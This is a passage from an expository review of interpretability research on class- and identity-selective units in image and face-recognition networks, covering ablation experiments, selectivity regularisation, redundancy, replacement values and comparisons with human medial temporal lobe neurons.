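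The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 networks the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing highly selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about classes other than the one it responds to most, gave similar results.

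Morcos and colleagues had a broader reason to doubt the value of selective units, because networks that generalised well tended to tolerate the loss of units. Networks trained on images with randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than normal networks as more units were silenced. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through them could mislead. They warned that the results might not extend to units selective for simpler features, because they had measured selectivity only for whole classes.

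Pooling units from different layers may explain part of the negative correlation. Units in early layers detect general features that help with every class, so their class selectivity is low, but all later layers depend on them. Units in late layers are more selective, but several often do much the same job. Pooling can therefore make unselective units look more important even if the more selective units matter more within each layer, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

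Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units from fully connected networks in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. When they ranked all the units of a digit-reading network together, removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing units at random. Removing the most informative units generally did the most damage when they ranked each layer separately.

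This cannot fully account for the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer and still found it was negative in the early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found that the link between selectivity and importance was weak in networks trained that way.

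### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but recorded accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer network, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and another on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Unit 115 in conv5 of the Places AlexNet responds most strongly to beds. Silencing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy for youth hostels by 23 points and for bedrooms by 15.

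The test set has 200 photographs of each kind of scene, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies:

change in overall accuracy = (sum of the changes in class accuracy) / 365.

A loss of 23 points in the youth hostel class therefore lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, equivalent to 46 photographs out of 73,000. The bedroom class adds 0.04 points, so the two classes together account for about half of the overall drop of 0.2. The rest is the net effect on the other 363 classes, a few of which improved slightly. Silencing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which alone lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

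Large losses on a single class, like the one from removing the bed unit, were common. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet no single removal in the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Removing more selective units tended to hurt overall accuracy less, in line with Morcos and colleagues' findings, but to hurt the worst-affected class more.

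Reporting the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will usually lose a few photographs by chance. Chance could hardly explain a loss of 46 photographs out of 200, but it may contribute to the smaller losses. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units, set one axis to zero and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit did. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in single units than in arbitrary mixtures of them.

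Random mixtures are a weak comparison, though. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a harder test, which is to find mixtures that are selective for a feature, such as curves, and remove those. If removing them harms recognition of round objects more than removing the curve-selective units does, the network relies more on a distributed code.

The bed unit is also a poor candidate for a localist code of scenes, because "bed" is not one of the 365 classes and the unit helps the network recognize several kinds of room that contain beds. Selectivity scores also don't reliably identify the class that removing a unit will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the units tested from other copies of AlexNet, far more than random guessing among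 365 classes would achieve.

### Removing units in groups

To see how many units a class depends on, Zhou and colleagues silenced conv5 units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. On average across all classes, removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

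Ten units are about 4% of conv5. Average class accuracy in the intact network was 50.6%, so after ten removals the network recognised only about one in ten photographs of the targeted class. Recognition of a scene therefore depends heavily on a small set of units in this layer rather than a single one. If it depended on a grandmother cell, almost the whole loss would occur at the first removal.

This experiment will overstate the damage if researchers choose the units and measure the loss on the same photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided the problem by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on others. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains,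 houses and trees.

Accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, weighted so that guessing would score 50%, fell from 81.4% to 64.0% without those four units, and to 53.5% without the top 20. Accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The ski-resort score is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. With 365 answers to choose from, the network probably rejects nearly all the other scenes correctly. If so, the share of ski resorts that it recognised fell from about 63% to about 7% without the top 20 units.

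Bau and colleagues also did the reverse, silencing the other 492 units and keeping only the top 20 for ski resorts. Accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. Across classes, removing a class's top 20 units left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

These sets of 20 must overlap a great deal, because 365 classes with 20 places each make 7,300 places for only 512 units. On average, a unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match a concept people can name better than units important to one class or none. A snow unit, for example, is useful for any snowy scene. The code for scenes in this layer thus looks sparse and distributed, because recognizing each scene depends mostly on a few units, and each of those units also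 helps with other scenes. As with AlexNet's butterfly unit, the same units might still be nearly localist for something simpler, such as snow.

The newer model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) arranges its units on a sheet, where face-selective units form clusters. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision component reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. This is strong evidence that these units specialise in faces as a category. Because the researchers suppressed many units at once, the experiment does not show how much any single unit matters, or whether identifying different people depends on different units.

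### Training for and against selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network tests whether that network now relies on it. It cannot show whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place, because training adjusted all the other units on the assumption that this one would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

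loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity.

Training reduces the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. The mean covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network for each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The following results are for three architectures trained to discourage selectivity.

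| Network | Images | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | down 0.5 points |
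| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | down about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and it was about 25% at α = 5.

A network could satisfy the penalty by shifting its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted sums of activations with the highest class selectivity. That maximum generally also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply shifted to combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, it stayed about the same whatever the penalty. Near the output, combinations of units still carried the class information that single units had lost, much as C minus D identifies the mug in the toy layer although neither unit does so alone.

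These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers do not need strongly class-selective units in their hidden layers. They do not contradict the result for the bed unit, because a network that has learned such a unit may depend on it even if a different training run could have produced an equally accurate network without one.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the training process to find out why networks learn selective units at all. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with four successive modules, for 90 epochs (passes through ImageNet's training images). Class selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It fell again over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

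The researchers silenced units at various points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this impaired recognition more in the early epochs than in later ones, while the effect of removing random units barely changed. The trend was less clear in the second module. In all three of these modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones throughout training. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage throughout.

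Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) to the first three modules. The penalty lowered accuracy throughout training when they applied it from the start, but when they switched it on after just one epoch, the network did about as well as one without a penalty. They conclude that selective units in these modules help the network begin learning and are mostly unneeded afterwards. They suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can make crude decisions by passing along class information from earlier ones.

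The timing is clear, but its cause is less certain, because a penalty this strong might disrupt the first epoch for reasons other than the loss of selective units. A mild penalty from the start (α = −1) made little difference to ResNet-50, and a penalty of that size improved accuracy in the earlier study of ResNet-18. Encouraging extra selectivity in the first epochs did not help.

### Redundancy and replacement values

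A unit may contribute to recognition even if silencing it does no damage, because other units may make the same contribution. Suppose the toy layer had two copies of unit A, the grandmother cell for the mug, and the network recognised a mug whenever either was active. The network would still recognise the mug if one copy were silenced.

Amjad and colleagues found redundancy on a larger scale in the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which had 500 units. About 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, yet the researchers had to silence around 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Removing any one of those 250 would probably have had little effect, although together they carried everything the network needed from that layer. Single removals can also miss units that are informative only in combination. For example, two units might each be active equally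 often for cats and dogs, but be both active or both inactive only when the image shows a cat, so telling the animals apart requires both units.

The effect of removing one unit also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to conv5 during training, overall accuracy fell by 2 points, but removing a single unit afterwards did much less damage to the worst-affected class. Dropout also reduced the number of conv5 units that matched a nameable concept. This means the information had spread across units, so the network's robustness did not come only from extra copies of selective units.

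*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models after parts are removed. Retraining allows far more compensation. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports experiments that removed parts of two ResNets according to weight size, then retrained the networks for 20 epochs. Accuracy recovered after the removal of any weight range except the largest 10%. This recovery shows that the network can find another solution, but it is little evidence of what the removed parts did before.

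Removing a unit can also mislead, because the experimenter has to replace its activation with some value. Suppose the toy network relies on C minus D and the experimenter sets C to 0, a value it never takes for the twelve images. The network then fails to recognise the mug from any side but still recognises the shoe from every side, so C looks essential for mugs and irrelevant to shoes. If the experimenter instead holds C at 7.5, which is within its normal range, the network recognises the mug from every side and the shoe from none. C no longer carries information about the image in either case, so only the choice of constant determines which object seems to depend on it.

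Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablating a component: "deletion", the loss of its information, and "spoofing", the false signal from the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whatever constant does the least damage. They tested this on components larger than single units in GPT-2-small, a language model, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did, so most of a typical component's apparent importance in this test came from using zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports a related problem, that three other popular ways of altering activations pushed them away from the values that occur naturally.

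Setting a removed unit to zero may not be a bad choice in vision networks. Morcos and colleagues found that setting filters in their CIFAR-10 networks to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because these networks set negative values to zero, which makes zero a common activation. AlexNet's butterfly unit, for instance, is at zero for most photographs of other things. Setting it to zero for a photograph of a Monarch therefore gives the next layer the value it usually receives when there is no butterfly. That signal is false, but the network has learned to handle it.

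Another approach is to copy in activations from a real image, which avoids choosing a constant. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons selective for speckle, or grainy image corruption, in a network that reconstructs images. Restoring those neurons alone did not improve the reconstruction, so selectivity was again a poor guide to which neurons mattered for the output.

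### Refitting a probe after the removal

Redundancy is also a problem for experiments that remove a direction (a particular mixture of units) instead of one unit. Jiang (2026) demonstrated this in *Refit the Probe*, using sequence models, which read strings of symbols, rather than vision networks. One task was to track a string's parity, meaning whether it so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Jiang trained a linear probe to read the answer from a layer, removed the direction the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left.

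The new probe did as well as the old one. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal in one model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. The information had therefore also been available in other directions before the removal. This means that removing one direction could not test whether the model needed the information, whether or not its performance fell.

Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. On parity and a task about the order of operations, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing equally many random directions eliminated less than 4%. The information was therefore essential, even though it had looked unused after a single removal.

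The same check would be useful in vision. Silencing a unit selective for one car might not affect recognition of that car. If a new probe can still read the car's identity from the remaining units, this result is not evidence that the network does not use that information. But a network does not always depend on information that a probe can read. In one of Jiang's trained models, removing 23 directions left a probe almost unable to read parity from the layer, and the model still solved the task.

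## Face networks in which single units pick out people

Engineers train face-recognition networks to identify individual people, so these networks are a better place to look for units that represent one person than object or scene classifiers are. In two face-recognition networks, researchers found single units that respond very differently to one person than to most others. These units help distinguish people, but a distributed code would also contain them. Neither study measured how a unit's response changes as the head turns.

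### A layer that is half active for every face

DeepID2+ set records for accuracy when Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) described it in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people, with two goals. The network had to name the person in each photograph. It also had to give two photographs similar activations if they showed the same person and dissimilar ones if they did not. For two photographs with activations f₁ and f₂, this second goal adds a penalty to the loss:

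same person: ½ ‖f₁ − f₂‖²

different people: ½ max(0, m − ‖f₁ − f₂‖)²

Here ‖f₁ − f₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of activations, and m is the margin beyond which different people are far enough apart. The penalty depends only on distances between whole patterns, so it does not favour units that specialise in one person.

For 46,594 photographs of people outside the training set, an average of 292 of the 512 units in the top hidden layer, or 57%, were active. Each unit was active for an average of 26,565 photographs, which is also 57% because both figures count the same pairs of a photograph and an active unit. Sun and colleagues call this code moderately sparse, but a code in which more than half the units respond to a face on average is not sparse in the usual sense. Sun, Wang and Tang (2015) add in the published version that the level of activity did not depend on dropout.

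They argue that units distinguish faces best when each is active for about half the faces. If each unit split the people in half independently of the others, 14 units would produce 16,384 patterns, enough to give everyone in the training set a different one. A localist code would need 12,000 units, one for each person, and this layer has enough units for at most about 4% of them.

Which units are active matters more than how strongly they respond. Sun and colleagues replaced every activation with a one or a zero and asked whether two photographs showed the same person. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs of people the network had not seen in training. Accuracy for a single network fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%, and was still 96.45% when they compared photographs just by counting the units that differed.

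The patterns are also consistent for each person. For each of the five people with the most photographs in LFW, the team ranked the units by their average activation. Units near the top of the ranking responded strongly to the person and much more weakly, on average, to everyone else. Units near the bottom were rarely active for the person. A unit might be reliably active for George Bush and reliably inactive for Colin Powell. A network that combines many units can use this inactivity to identify people, but a single inactive unit only slightly narrows down who is in the photograph, because an average unit is inactive for 43% of all photographs.

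### What 97% accuracy means for one unit

Sun and colleagues also looked for the one unit that best separated each person's photographs from everyone else's. For some people, this unit was about 97% accurate. As they argue, this is evidence that units are selective for identity, but it falls well short of showing a grandmother cell.

One reason is the way they calculated accuracy, which gives the person's own photographs as much weight in total as all the others:

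balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2 = (1 + informedness) / 2.

Some such balancing is necessary because otherwise a unit that never responded would score 99% for a person who appears in 1% of the photographs. Even with balancing, false alarms can far outnumber hits, as with AlexNet's Monarchs. If the person appears in 1% of the photographs and the unit's recall and specificity are both 97%, about three quarters of its responses above the threshold are to other people.

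AlexNet's best Monarch unit has an informedness of 0.91, which the formula converts to a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, almost as high as that of the best units in DeepID2+. Yet no unit in AlexNet responded to even a tenth of the images in its preferred category more strongly than to every image outside it.

The other reason is that choosing the best unit for each person produces apparent specialists even in a fully distributed code. If 512 units each ranked all people in an unrelated random order, any given person would on average be in the top 0.2% for at least one unit, and that unit would look like a specialist in that person. Real units overlap in what they respond to, and photographs of one person differ, so the effect is weaker in practice. But a distributed code with consistent responses should still produce a high score for the best of many units.

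Sun and colleagues cross-validated their scores by measuring accuracy on held-out photographs. This protects against luck with particular photographs, but it does not remove the effect of choosing the best unit, because a person's place in a unit's ranking carries over to new photographs. They also seem to have had more than 512 candidates, because their rankings run past 600. They probably counted a unit's responses to a photograph and to its mirror image separately.

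None of the people tested were in DeepID2+'s training set, so the familiarity objection applies here as it did to the experiments that showed monkeys human strangers. The experiment also cannot support grandmother cells, because training could not have dedicated a unit to someone who was not in the training photographs.

### Identity-selective units in VGG-Face

VGG-Face is a version of VGG-16 trained to identify 2,622 people. It has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, FC6, FC7 and the output layer, FC8. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) searched every layer for units that pick out people, using ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. The training set included 23 of these celebrities.

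Wang and colleagues checked that the network could distinguish the 50 celebrities by retraining a copy of its output layer on two thirds of the photographs. With this layer, the network correctly identified the celebrity in 94.2% of the remaining photographs. They used the original network for everything else. They appear to have counted each filter at each image position in the convolutional layers as a separate unit, because they say that later layers have fewer units, even though those layers have more filters.

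They called a unit identity-selective if a one-way analysis of variance found a reliable difference between its responses to the 50 people. With ten photographs of each person, the test calculates

F = 10 × (variance of the 50 average responses) / (average variance within one person's photographs).

F is about 1 for a unit whose response is unrelated to identity, and it grows as the average responses to different people spread out or as each person's photographs produce more similar responses. Wang and colleagues required P < 0.01, so a unit unrelated to identity would pass less than once in a hundred tests. This threshold corresponds to an F of roughly 1.6, at which identity accounts for about 15% of the variation in the unit's response, compared with the 10% expected by chance. It is therefore sensible for detecting an effect of identity but far too low for identifying specialized units.

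For a unit to "encode" a person, its response to that person also had to be at least two standard deviations above its mean response to everyone. Wang and colleagues called a unit that encoded one person a single-identity unit, and a unit that encoded several people a multiple-identity unit.

The rule can miss units that carry a lot of information about identity. If a unit's average response is 10 for half of the 50 people and 0 for the other half, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 5. The threshold is then 15, so the unit encodes nobody, even though its response distinguishes one half of the celebrities from the other. No unit can encode more than ten of the 50 people by this rule. Many units like those in DeepID2+ would probably belong to neither group.

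The rule can also classify units as specialists when they have none of a specialist's properties. Suppose a unit's 50 average responses follow a bell curve, with no gap between the highest and the next. If the rule uses the standard deviation of the 50 averages, as its description suggests, there is about a two-in-three chance that the unit would count as encoding at least one person, and a more than one-in-three chance that it would count as encoding exactly one. A cell like those Chang and Tsao recorded, which fires in proportion to a face's position along one axis, could easily qualify as a single-identity cell. The rule is far less strict than Gale and colleagues' localist test.

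### Where the units are

Every layer of VGG-Face contained identity-selective units. Their share was high in the earliest layers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to simple features such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful makeup, and high again near the output. Wang and colleagues plot the share for each layer without listing the figures, and compare it with the share in a sample of human neurons tested on the same photographs, where 76 of 667 (11.4%) were identity-selective.

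| Layers | Single-identity units | Multiple-identity units |
|---|---|---|
| First ten convolutional layers | not significantly more common than in humans | less common than in humans |
| Last three convolutional layers | more common | less common |
| FC6, FC7 and FC8 | more common | more common |

Multiple-identity units were a subset of the 11.4%, so they must have made up less than 11.4% of every convolutional layer. The average and maximum number of people encoded by each of these units also increased towards the output.

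The high share of identity-selective units in the early layers suggests that a unit can pass the analysis of variance without representing a person. For example, a unit that detects dark pixels in the upper corner of a photograph will pass because it responds differently, on average, to people with different hair.

### Reading identity from selected units

Wang and colleagues tested what each group of units could contribute by training a classifier to identify the person from that group's activations. They used a support vector machine with a radial basis function, which compares a new pattern with stored patterns by their distance. Unlike a linear probe, it can separate people whom no weighted sum of the activations would separate, so it may find information that the network's next layer cannot use.

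They trained the classifier on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every photograph had been tested. With 50 people, chance accuracy was 2%. Accuracy rose through the network and levelled off over the last five layers, from the final convolutional layer to the output. Nearly all of this accuracy came from the identity-selective units. In the early layers, accuracy was higher with these units alone than with the whole layer, and higher still with the single-identity and multiple-identity units among them. Using only the units that had failed the analysis of variance, the classifier could not tell the people apart.

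The team then repeated the test with other images.

| Images | Relation to the original photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 photographs of 50 other celebrities | new | similar to the originals |
| Cartoons in four styles | altered copies | less accurate, same units responsible |
| Mooney images, reduced to pure black and white | altered copies | less accurate, same units responsible |
| 500 caricatures of 50 celebrities | new | less accurate, with early layers failing completely |
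| Upside-down faces | altered copies | less accurate, declining in later layers |
| 500 photographs of objects in 50 categories | new | barely any discrimination |

The selection itself partly produces the contrast between selected and unselected units, because units chosen for showing no reliable difference between people add little useful information to a weighted sum. The more flexible classifier could also have used other information, such as combinations of activations that occur only for some people. Its failure suggests that the unselected units held little of that information either. Wang and colleagues got similar results with equal numbers of selected and unselected units, so group size does not explain the difference.

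Another problem is that they selected units using all 500 photographs, including those on which they later tested the classifier. A unit can pass the analysis of variance partly by luck, because it happens to respond similarly to several photographs of one person. If one of those is a test photograph, the classifier benefits from the same coincidence. The cartoons, Mooney images and upside-down faces do not solve this, because they were made from the photographs used for selection.

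The photographs of 50 other celebrities solve this problem and are the best evidence in this part of the study. The selected units again contributed most to telling people apart, although they had been chosen for their responses to the original 50 celebrities. Wang and colleagues describe the second group's faces as new to the network, but they list the overlap with its training set only for the original group. The network may have seen some of the second group during training, since both groups came from the same collection and its training set included nearly half of the first.

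This success with other people counts against a localist interpretation. A unit that stood for Hugh Jackman, one of the 23 familiar celebrities, should not help to distinguish 50 other people, but a unit that responds to a certain jaw shape should. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they left out the 23 familiar people, so the selectivity they measured does not depend on the network having learned the person.

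### Silencing single-identity and multiple-identity units

Wang and colleagues then set groups of units to zero. As a baseline, they silenced a random share of the units after every convolutional layer. Removing 10% reduced accuracy slightly, mostly in later layers. Removing 30% to 50% badly damaged the later layers, and removing 70% or more left the classifier unable to identify anybody.

Losses accumulate across layers in this design. A signal that had to pass through one particular unit in each of the 13 convolutional layers would have a 25% chance of surviving when 10% of units were silent (0.9¹³), and a 1% chance when 30% were. The network performs better than these figures suggest because it has many parallel routes. Silencing 30% of the units in a single layer had little effect on later layers, except when it was the first layer.

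Removing all single-identity units lowered accuracy about as much as removing 10% of all units at random. Removing all multiple-identity units lowered it less, leaving it close to that of the intact network. Removing both kinds lowered it about as much as removing 30% of all units at random.

Judging how important these units were requires knowing how many were removed, but Wang and colleagues do not report this number for any of the three lesions. If single-identity units made up 10% of the network, removing them did no more harm than removing the same number of average units, but if they made up 2%, each was about five times as important as an average unit. The multiple-identity units made up less than 11.4% of each convolutional layer, so the small effect of removing them is compatible with their being about as important as other units, or less.

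The combined lesion seems to support the researchers' conclusion that single-identity and multiple-identity units can compensate for each other, but its effect may have been close to the sum of the separate effects. Removing one group did as much harm as a random loss of about 10%, and removing the other did somewhat less. Removing both matched a random loss of 30%, but the plotted random lesions increase in steps of 20 points from 10%, so there was no 20% lesion to compare with.

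Two features of the measurements limit what the lesions show about single people. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by applying their classifier to each layer, so the results show whether the damaged layers still contained identity, not whether the network would have named the person correctly. They also reported accuracy over all 50 people. None of these lesions tested the localist prediction that silencing the units selective for Hugh Jackman will impair recognition of him and spare the other 49. Zhou and colleagues did find large losses for single scene classes.

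The team also shuffled the network's weights, either within each small filter or across a whole layer, and recognition gradually collapsed as they shuffled more. This confirms that recognition depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't show whether single units represent individual people.

### A comparison with 667 human neurons

The human neurons came from eight patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus. These are parts of the medial temporal lobe, where Quian Quiroga and colleagues found the neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston. Each of the 500 photographs appeared for one second, and the patients pressed a button whenever one repeated.

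To compare brain and network, Wang and colleagues calculated how differently the neurons responded to each pair of people, did the same for the units of each layer, and correlated the two sets of differences. They measured difference as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the responses to the two people across all the neurons or units. A positive correlation between the two sets means that people who produce similar patterns in the brain also tend to produce similar patterns in the network, which can happen without any neuron matching any unit.

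The later layers correlated significantly with the human neurons, most strongly at the output. A monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing, best matched the intermediate and fairly late layers. One would expect this order if both systems proceed from visual features towards identity.

The human correlation may be very weak, however. An earlier version of the study, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain*, used 490 neurons, 46 of them identity-selective, from five patients. The correlations it plots for all 50 people are no higher than about 0.06, so differences in the network accounted for less than 1% of the variation in differences between the neurons' responses. The 2022 paper bases its main comparison on the ten people whom the neurons encoded most often, and reports a similar pattern for all 50.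 These low correlations mean that the resemblance is loose, but they do not prove that the two codes differ, because recordings of single neurons that see each photograph only once are noisy.

Brain scans also gave a different result for the late layers. *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Jiahui, 2023) compared networks with people's judgements of moving faces and with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures activity across much larger patches of tissue. Intermediate layers matched both, but the late layers that extract identity regardless of view did not. The two studies can both be right because they measured different parts of the brain in different ways, but the agreement between output layers and human face recognition does not hold in general.

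Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network has a larger share of identity-selective units than the medial temporal lobe because it only recognises faces, whereas the medial temporal lobe has many other functions. Noise also complicates this comparison. A network unit gives exactly the same response each time it receives the same photograph, but a neuron's response varies, which makes the same degree of selectivity harder to detect in the brain.

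A larger study of the same kind, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,577 neurons from 12 patients who saw the same 500 photographs. It found 53 single-identity neurons and 102 multiple-identity neurons, which encoded 2.5 people on average. The analysis of variance used a looser criterion, P < 0.05, so up to 79 of these 155 neurons could have passed by chance. The total is clearly above chance, but many individual neurons may be mislabelled.

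VGG-Face's output layer has 2,622 units, each trained to respond to one person, and only 23 of those people were among the 50 celebrities in the test. In the larger human sample, 3.4% of neurons were single-identity, which would be equivalent to 88 units in the output layer. Wang and colleagues found that the layer's share of single-identity units was higher than the share of such neurons in their own human sample. Unless that sample had a far smaller share than the larger one, most of the layer's single-identity units had been trained to recognise someone who was not in the test, and preferred one of the 50 celebrities only because the two people look alike.

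### Units that prefer a region of face space

Resemblance also explains many of the multiple-identity units. Wang and colleagues arranged the 500 photographs on a flat map using t-SNE, which places photographs close together if they produce similar activations in a layer. On the maps for FC6 and FC7, photographs of the same person formed clusters. One direction roughly separated men from women, and people with darker skin were together in one corner.

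For each unit, the researchers plotted the strength of its response to every photograph at that photograph's place on the map, and smoothed the result into a continuous surface. They shuffled the responses among the photographs 1,000 times to estimate how high the surface would rise by chance. If the real surface was higher than chance over a large enough area, they called that area the unit's tuning region.

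Among the multiple-identity units, 24.9% in FC6 and 36.5% in FC7 encoded people who were close together on the map. A typical tuning region covered 5% to 6% of the map. Wang and colleagues call this region-based coding and propose it as a stage between units that measure features and units that identify people.

A network can build such a region from simpler units. Suppose one unit responds to narrow faces, another to dark hair and a third to thick eyebrows, each covering a large part of face space. A unit in the next layer that adds their activations and subtracts a high enough threshold will respond to every face with all three features and to no others. These faces occupy a much smaller part of the space. This mechanism is a reasonable proposal, but Wang and colleagues did not trace these steps through VGG-Face, so their data do not test it directly.

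The result for human neurons was similar. Cao and colleagues found that 42 of the 102 multiple-identity neurons (41%) preferred people who looked alike, combining neurons found with maps from four layers. With the FC7 map alone, the number was 30 (29%), which is the fairer comparison with 36.5% of the units in FC7.

The evidence from the brain is also more independent. Cao and colleagues made their maps from the photographs and the network, without using neural responses. In the test of VGG-Face, each layer's map came from that layer's own activations, so the units helped shape the map that was meant to explain their preferences. Any one of the 4,096 units would have contributed very little, but many units with similar preferences would together move the people they respond to closer to each other on the map.

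A flat map also distorts distances among patterns that vary in thousands of dimensions, so two similar people may end up far apart. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with other mapping methods, and in the full set of activations the people a unit encoded were closer together than people it did not encode, so the finding is probably not an artefact of t-SNE. However, it does not explain 75% of the multiple-identity units in FC6 and 63% of those in FC7.

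Some human neurons respond to people who are connected in memory, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, whatever their faces look like, a preference that VGG-Face could hardly have learned. Of the 62 multiple-identity neurons that Cao and colleagues tested for visual and conceptual similarity, 16 preferred people who looked alike, six preferred people who were conceptually connected, 21 preferred people with both kinds of similarity and 19 showed neither pattern. Unlike a neuron that stood for one acquaintance, neurons tuned to a region of face space did not distinguish between people the patients knew and people they did not, and their regions predicted how they would respond to new faces.

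Region-based coding may also explain why a unit can appear to encode only one person. If the 2,622 people that VGG-Face learned were spread evenly over the map, a region covering 5% of it would contain about 130 of them. The same region would contain only two or three of the 50 people in the test, and a slightly smaller region might contain only one. Single-identity units did have smaller tuning regions than the multiple-identity units that preferred similar people. Whether a unit is "single-identity" depends partly on how many people the experimenter includes. Plaut and McclellandElided raised this objection about a monkey neuron tested on 27 faces.

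### Mostly frontal photographs

Most of the 500 photographs showed faces from the front, and most of the expressions were neutral. A unit like B in the toy layer, which responds to the kettle only from the front, could therefore pass as a single-identity unit. If nine of a person's ten photographs were frontal and the unit responded with 9 to each of those and 0 to the profile, its average response to that person would still be 8.1.

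Wang and colleagues report in the supplement that the network can also distinguish people in profile. This check measures how well a classifier can identify people from a layer's responses. Units C and D in the toy layer show that a classifier can do this even when every unit's response changes with the view. The researchers also describe the similar results for upright and upside-down faces in the early and middle layers as a form of viewpoint invariance. But turning a head hides some parts of the face and reveals others, which turning a photograph upside down does not do.

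DeepID2+ leaves the same question open, because Sun and colleagues did not sort their photographs by head angle. They covered parts of faces and found that the pattern of activations in the top layer stayed largely stable, with accuracy still above 90% when 40% of the face was hidden. This tolerance of missing information may help when a turned head hides one eye. Measuring view tolerance in either network would require comparing each unit's responses to photographs of the same person at several known angles. Such a test can also show whether a unit that helps to identify people responds to the angle itself.

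## A face network whose units all carry identity, gender and viewpoint

In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) measured identity, gender and viewpoint in the same units of a face-recognition network. They found that a unit's response can depend strongly on who is in a photograph and hardly at all on the angle of the head, while the layer as a whole still encodes that angle to within a few degrees.

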